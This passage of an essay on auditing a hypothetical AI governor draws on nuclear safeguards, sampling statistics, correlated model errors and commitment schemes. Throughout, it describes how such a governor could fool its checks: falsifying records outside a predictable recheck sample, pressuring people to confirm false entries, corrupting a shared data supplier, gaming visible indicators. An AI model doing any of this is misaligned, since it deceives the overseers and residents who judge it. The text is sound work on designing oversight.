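Outsiders could collect data on prices, lights and crime victims themselves, but they may not have access to an AI governor's databases. Nuclear safeguards are the most developed practice of measuring inside the premises of a party that may cheat. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to make bombs.

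Inspectors close containers with seals. One common type is a metal cap with random scratches on its inner surface, which the agency photographs before use and checks against the photographs when the seal is returned. A seal reveals that someone has opened a container only if nobody can remove and replace the seal without leaving a trace. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of seal, not all of them used in nuclear work, and found quick and cheap ways to defeat every one.

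Seals and accounts also cover only what a country has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, including visits to undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours' notice. Short notice leaves less time to hide things, but inspectors still have to know where to go. An exiled opposition group, not an inspector, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

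Environmental samples can reveal nuclear work that has already stopped. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis pointed to several occasions. Satellite images then showed disguised buildings that seemed to hold waste from the separation, and North Korea refused to let inspectors into them.

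However, finding a particle does not explain how it got there. Samples taken in Iran in 2003 contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran attributed to second-hand equipment from abroad. Later analysis largely supported that account for many of the particles. Satellite images, meanwhile, show only the outside of buildings. Syria built what the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor inside a plain square building, and inspectors did not know about it until after Israel bombed it in 2007.

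In the region, the outside log of the register does the job of the seals. The log would not reveal a second database that the governor never mentioned, so inspectors need the right to search the governor's computers without saying in advance what they are looking for. A copy of last year's deleted files might serve as an environmental sample. If the governor refuses access, it should fail the quarter, because gaps in the records are hard to repair. After Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in 2022, the agency concluded that it could not fully account for the centrifuges Iran had made since.

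### How many records to recheck

Nuclear inspectors remeasure a random sample rather than everything. The sample is large enough to give them a good chance of noticing if enough material for a bomb has gone missing. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The rechecks of the jobseekers' register work the same way.

If somebody has altered a share p of the records, one random recheck misses the alterations with probability 1 − p, and n rechecks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

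1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Share of records altered | Rechecks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly matters when it is large. A country with 10 million records needs the same 299 rechecks as one with 100,000. The clerks need somewhat fewer rechecks for a small set, because they never check the same record twice. If 12 of the region's 12,000 closures were false, about 2,650 rechecks would be enough.

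All this assumes that the AI governor cannot predict which records the clerks will draw. If it knows the 299 records in advance, it can leave them alone and falsify any of the others, and the chance of catching it drops to zero. Picking the sample with software on a computer the governor runs offers little protection. The office could draw the sample by public lottery from the outside copy of the register.

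The formula also assumes that the governor cannot influence the recheck. If it persuades half the people whose entries it falsified to tell the clerk they have a job, a recheck of a false entry exposes it only half the time, and the clerks need 598 rechecks at p = 1% instead of 299. The governor could also falsify only the entries of people who have moved away or never answer the door, and then the clerks would find no false entries however many interviews they completed. The clerks should therefore count the people they cannot reach, and treat a sudden increase as a finding.

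Honest mistakes make tampering harder to detect than the table suggests. If clerks normally get 2% of closures wrong, finding a single false closure doesn't show tampering. Tampering with another 1% would raise the expected number of errors in 299 rechecks from six to nine, and chance alone often produces a difference that size. The office would need about 2,600 rechecks to tell a 3% error rate from a 2% one with a 5% risk of error each way.

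### How many sources an attacker must control

Rechecking compares the register with the people in it, so it cannot find a woman who lost her job but isn't in the register. To find people like her, the assembly needs other sources and a way to combine them.

Five sources might put unemployment at 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.3%, 5.4% and 5.6%. Their average is 5.32%, and an attacker who controls only one of them can bring it to 5.0% by changing the 5.6 to 4.0. The median, the middle value, is harder to move. An attacker who controls the two highest sources and sets both to zero only lowers the median to 5.1%, so the AI governor still fails. An attacker who controls three of the five can set the median to any value. In general, as long as attackers control fewer than half the sources, the median stays within the range of the honest sources' figures.

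That protection disappears if all five sources depend on one supplier, because the attacker then has to control only that supplier. The sources might all store their data with the same company, draw their samples from the same list of addresses, or use the same AI model to classify jobs.

Adding sources does little to protect against a shared supplier. If the governor has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of five sources, the chance that it controls a majority is 0.9%. If there is also a 5% chance that it controls a supplier they all share, the total rises to 5.8%. With 101 sources, it would still be 5%. The assembly would gain more from replacing the shared supplier than from paying for 96 more sources.

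A median also requires sources that measure the same thing. Payroll records and a household survey define work differently, so the office would first have to adjust for their usual difference, and whoever calculates the adjustment can change the median. A large disagreement between sources should start an investigation even when the median is acceptable, because the outlier may be the only source that hasn't been manipulated.

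### Why independence is hard to establish

Sources that agree are not necessarily independent. Two measures of unemployment may agree because both accurately measure the same labour market or because they share a fault, and the agreement looks the same in either case. Only their errors reveal the difference, and nobody can identify those errors without knowing the correct figure.

Researchers can measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, because test questions come with answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models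 had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable, and AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both papers predate the current models and rely largely on test questions, so neither shows how often today's systems would overlook the same false entry in a register. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that another company's model provides an independent check.

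Assuming that auditors' errors are independent can greatly understate how many false entries they all miss. If three AI auditors each miss 10% of false entries independently, only 0.1% will get past all three. If half of each auditor's misses are entries worded in a way that fools them all, at least 5% will get past all three, which is 50 times as many.

The statistical office could test whether its own sources make errors independently. It could take 1,000 people whose circumstances clerks had confirmed in person, and count how many of them both sources get wrong. If payroll data are wrong about 4% of them and the household survey about 5%, both would be wrong about roughly two people if the errors were independent. Fifteen would suggest a common cause. Even a good result would cover only ordinary mistakes. Two sources can have unrelated typing errors and still run on servers with the same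 password, so somebody also has to trace who supplies each source with its staff, software and lists.

### When the check becomes the target

Independent sources have often worked partly because nobody was trying to corrupt them. Governments had no reason to manipulate night lights when only a few economists looked at them. An AI governor whose promotion depended on bright satellite images could leave the streetlights on.

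In Argentina, the government put pressure on the inflation estimates that drew attention. Cavallo recounts that it fined private economists and threatened them with prison, and seven provinces announced they would stop publishing their own estimates. He says the government could not interfere with his remote data collection. It might still have pressed the supermarket to change its website, which would have been easier once the index was famous.

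Argentina's government understated inflation less in the GDP deflator, a measure of prices across the whole economy, than in the better-known consumer price index. The two had long moved closely together, but after 2007 the deflator rose significantly faster. Cavallo suggests this was because a lower deflator would have made reported growth implausibly high, and because the media rarely followed it. The deflator still rose considerably less than online prices, so obscure indicators are probably safer from manipulation than well-known ones, but not immune to it.

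The assembly could try to keep its indicators obscure by rotating them. It might prepare 20, such as job advertisements, rail commuting and sales of work boots, and draw five by lot after each quarter ends. If the governor has manipulated five of the 20, there is about a 7% chance that at least three of them will be drawn, enough to control the median. It would have to manipulate ten for an even chance. However, the twentieth-best measure of employment is probably a poor one, and a panel that relies on poor measures will sometimes fail a good governor. A governor could also affect many of the 20 at once by influencing a supplier they share.

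A census or an annual tax return that arrives a year later can also expose an earlier falsehood, as census data did for the Chinese mayors, but by the time historians compare the figures, the promotion has already happened. The assembly would have to wait for the late data before voting, and keep the governor's powers unchanged in the meantime so that the governor could not use new authority to alter the data. Waiting would delay an honest governor's new authority by a year, which seems a small loss when the promotion is permanent.

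Paper records take longer to falsify than a database. When someone leaves the jobseekers' register, they could sign a numbered slip giving the reason, and the job centre could post a copy to an archive that the assembly runs. If the system closed an entry after a missed phone call, there would be no slip for it. Faking 3,000 slips would mean forging 3,000 signatures, which takes people or physical machines and gives somebody a chance to notice. A signed slip can still be false, because someone who wants their benefits processed quickly may sign whatever the job centre puts in front of them.

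### What to keep secret

Keeping indicators secret conflicts with the idea that anyone being judged should know the standard in advance. It is uncertain whether an AI governor deserves fairness for its own sake, but the assembly has a practical reason to tell it the criteria. A governor that doesn't know people care about clean air may neglect it. Residents have a stronger claim to know the criteria because they are choosing who governs them. If the criteria are secret, residents cannot object to a bad one or check that officials did not pick the indicators after seeing the results.

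The assembly can reduce this conflict by publishing the standard and keeping the sample secret. The governor and the public would know that unemployment must be at most 5%, how the office defines unemployment, and which 20 indicators could count. Nobody would know which 299 people the clerks will visit or which five indicators the lottery will choose. Argentina's law protected the names of the sampled shops for the same reason, though the method of the index was public.

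If some detail has to stay hidden for the whole trial, such as the locations of extra air samplers, the assembly can still prove later that it didn't change them. It would write down the list of locations, add a long random number, and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer derives from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the list, but once the assembly publishes the list and the number after the vote, anyone can recompute the hash, and changing even one address would give a different code. Officials therefore couldn't alter the list unnoticed, though residents would still have had no say in where the samplers went. The secret may also leak, because a governor that repairs the roads and manages the electricity supply could probably find a new sampler on its own.

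### Second and third sources for the region

The region already has a register, a set of air monitors and a telephone poll. For each of the three conditions, the assembly could add two sources that work differently.

| | Second source | Its weakness | Third source | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Interviews at random addresses | Too imprecise near 5% | Payroll tax received by the bank | Misses informal and much self-employed work |
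| Air quality | Dust on filters, weighed by an outside laboratory | Few sites, results weeks late | Satellite estimates | Fail under cloud, imprecise at street level |
| Approval | Anonymous paper questionnaires | Low response | Numbers of people leaving the region | People also move for other reasons |

The household interviews are the best check on the unemployment figure because they include people who were never in the register. With a sample of 4,000, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. If the true rate were 4.9%, the survey would show a rate above 5% nearly four times in ten, so it cannot decide a close case. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would require a sample of more than 150,000. The assembly should use the survey to detect large lies, such as a reported 4.9% when the true rate is 6%, and rely on rechecks of individual records when the result is close. Payroll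 tax records would count the 3,000 park-sweepers as employed if they were paid that quarter, so these records help much more against tampering than against gaming.

The air-quality filters and monitors are in the same places, so street-washing lorries would lower the readings from both. Only the satellite readings would be unaffected. The assembly could put some filters in randomly chosen gardens and move them every month.

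Approval is the hardest of the three. Paper questionnaires may reduce the effect of fear on people's answers, as answering in private did in the crime survey, but people have to believe that nobody can trace the paper. Departures from the region are harder to fake and partly reflect what people think of living there, but they also rise when a neighbouring region opens a factory. None of the three sources corrects for persuasion. The paper questionnaires and household interviews would also use the same address list, which in many governments is an ordinary administrative file that the AI governor might maintain.

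With three sources for each condition, the assembly has to decide how many must pass the governor. A rough calculation assumes that each source has an independent 5% chance per quarter of wrongly failing a good governor, and that a bad governor has a single, independent 20% chance of corrupting each source for the whole trial.

| Rule for one condition | Good governor passes four quarters | Bad governor controls the result |
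|---|---|---|
| Two of the three sources must pass | 97% | 10% |
| All three must pass | 54% | 0.8% |

Two sources out of three may be enough for an early promotion that officials can reverse next month. For the last promotion, the assembly should probably require all three and accept that a good governor may need several attempts. The 0.8% figure assumes that the sources are independent. If one address list or one software company can corrupt all three, the figure goes back to 20%, and requiring three passes mostly makes it harder for honest governors to succeed.
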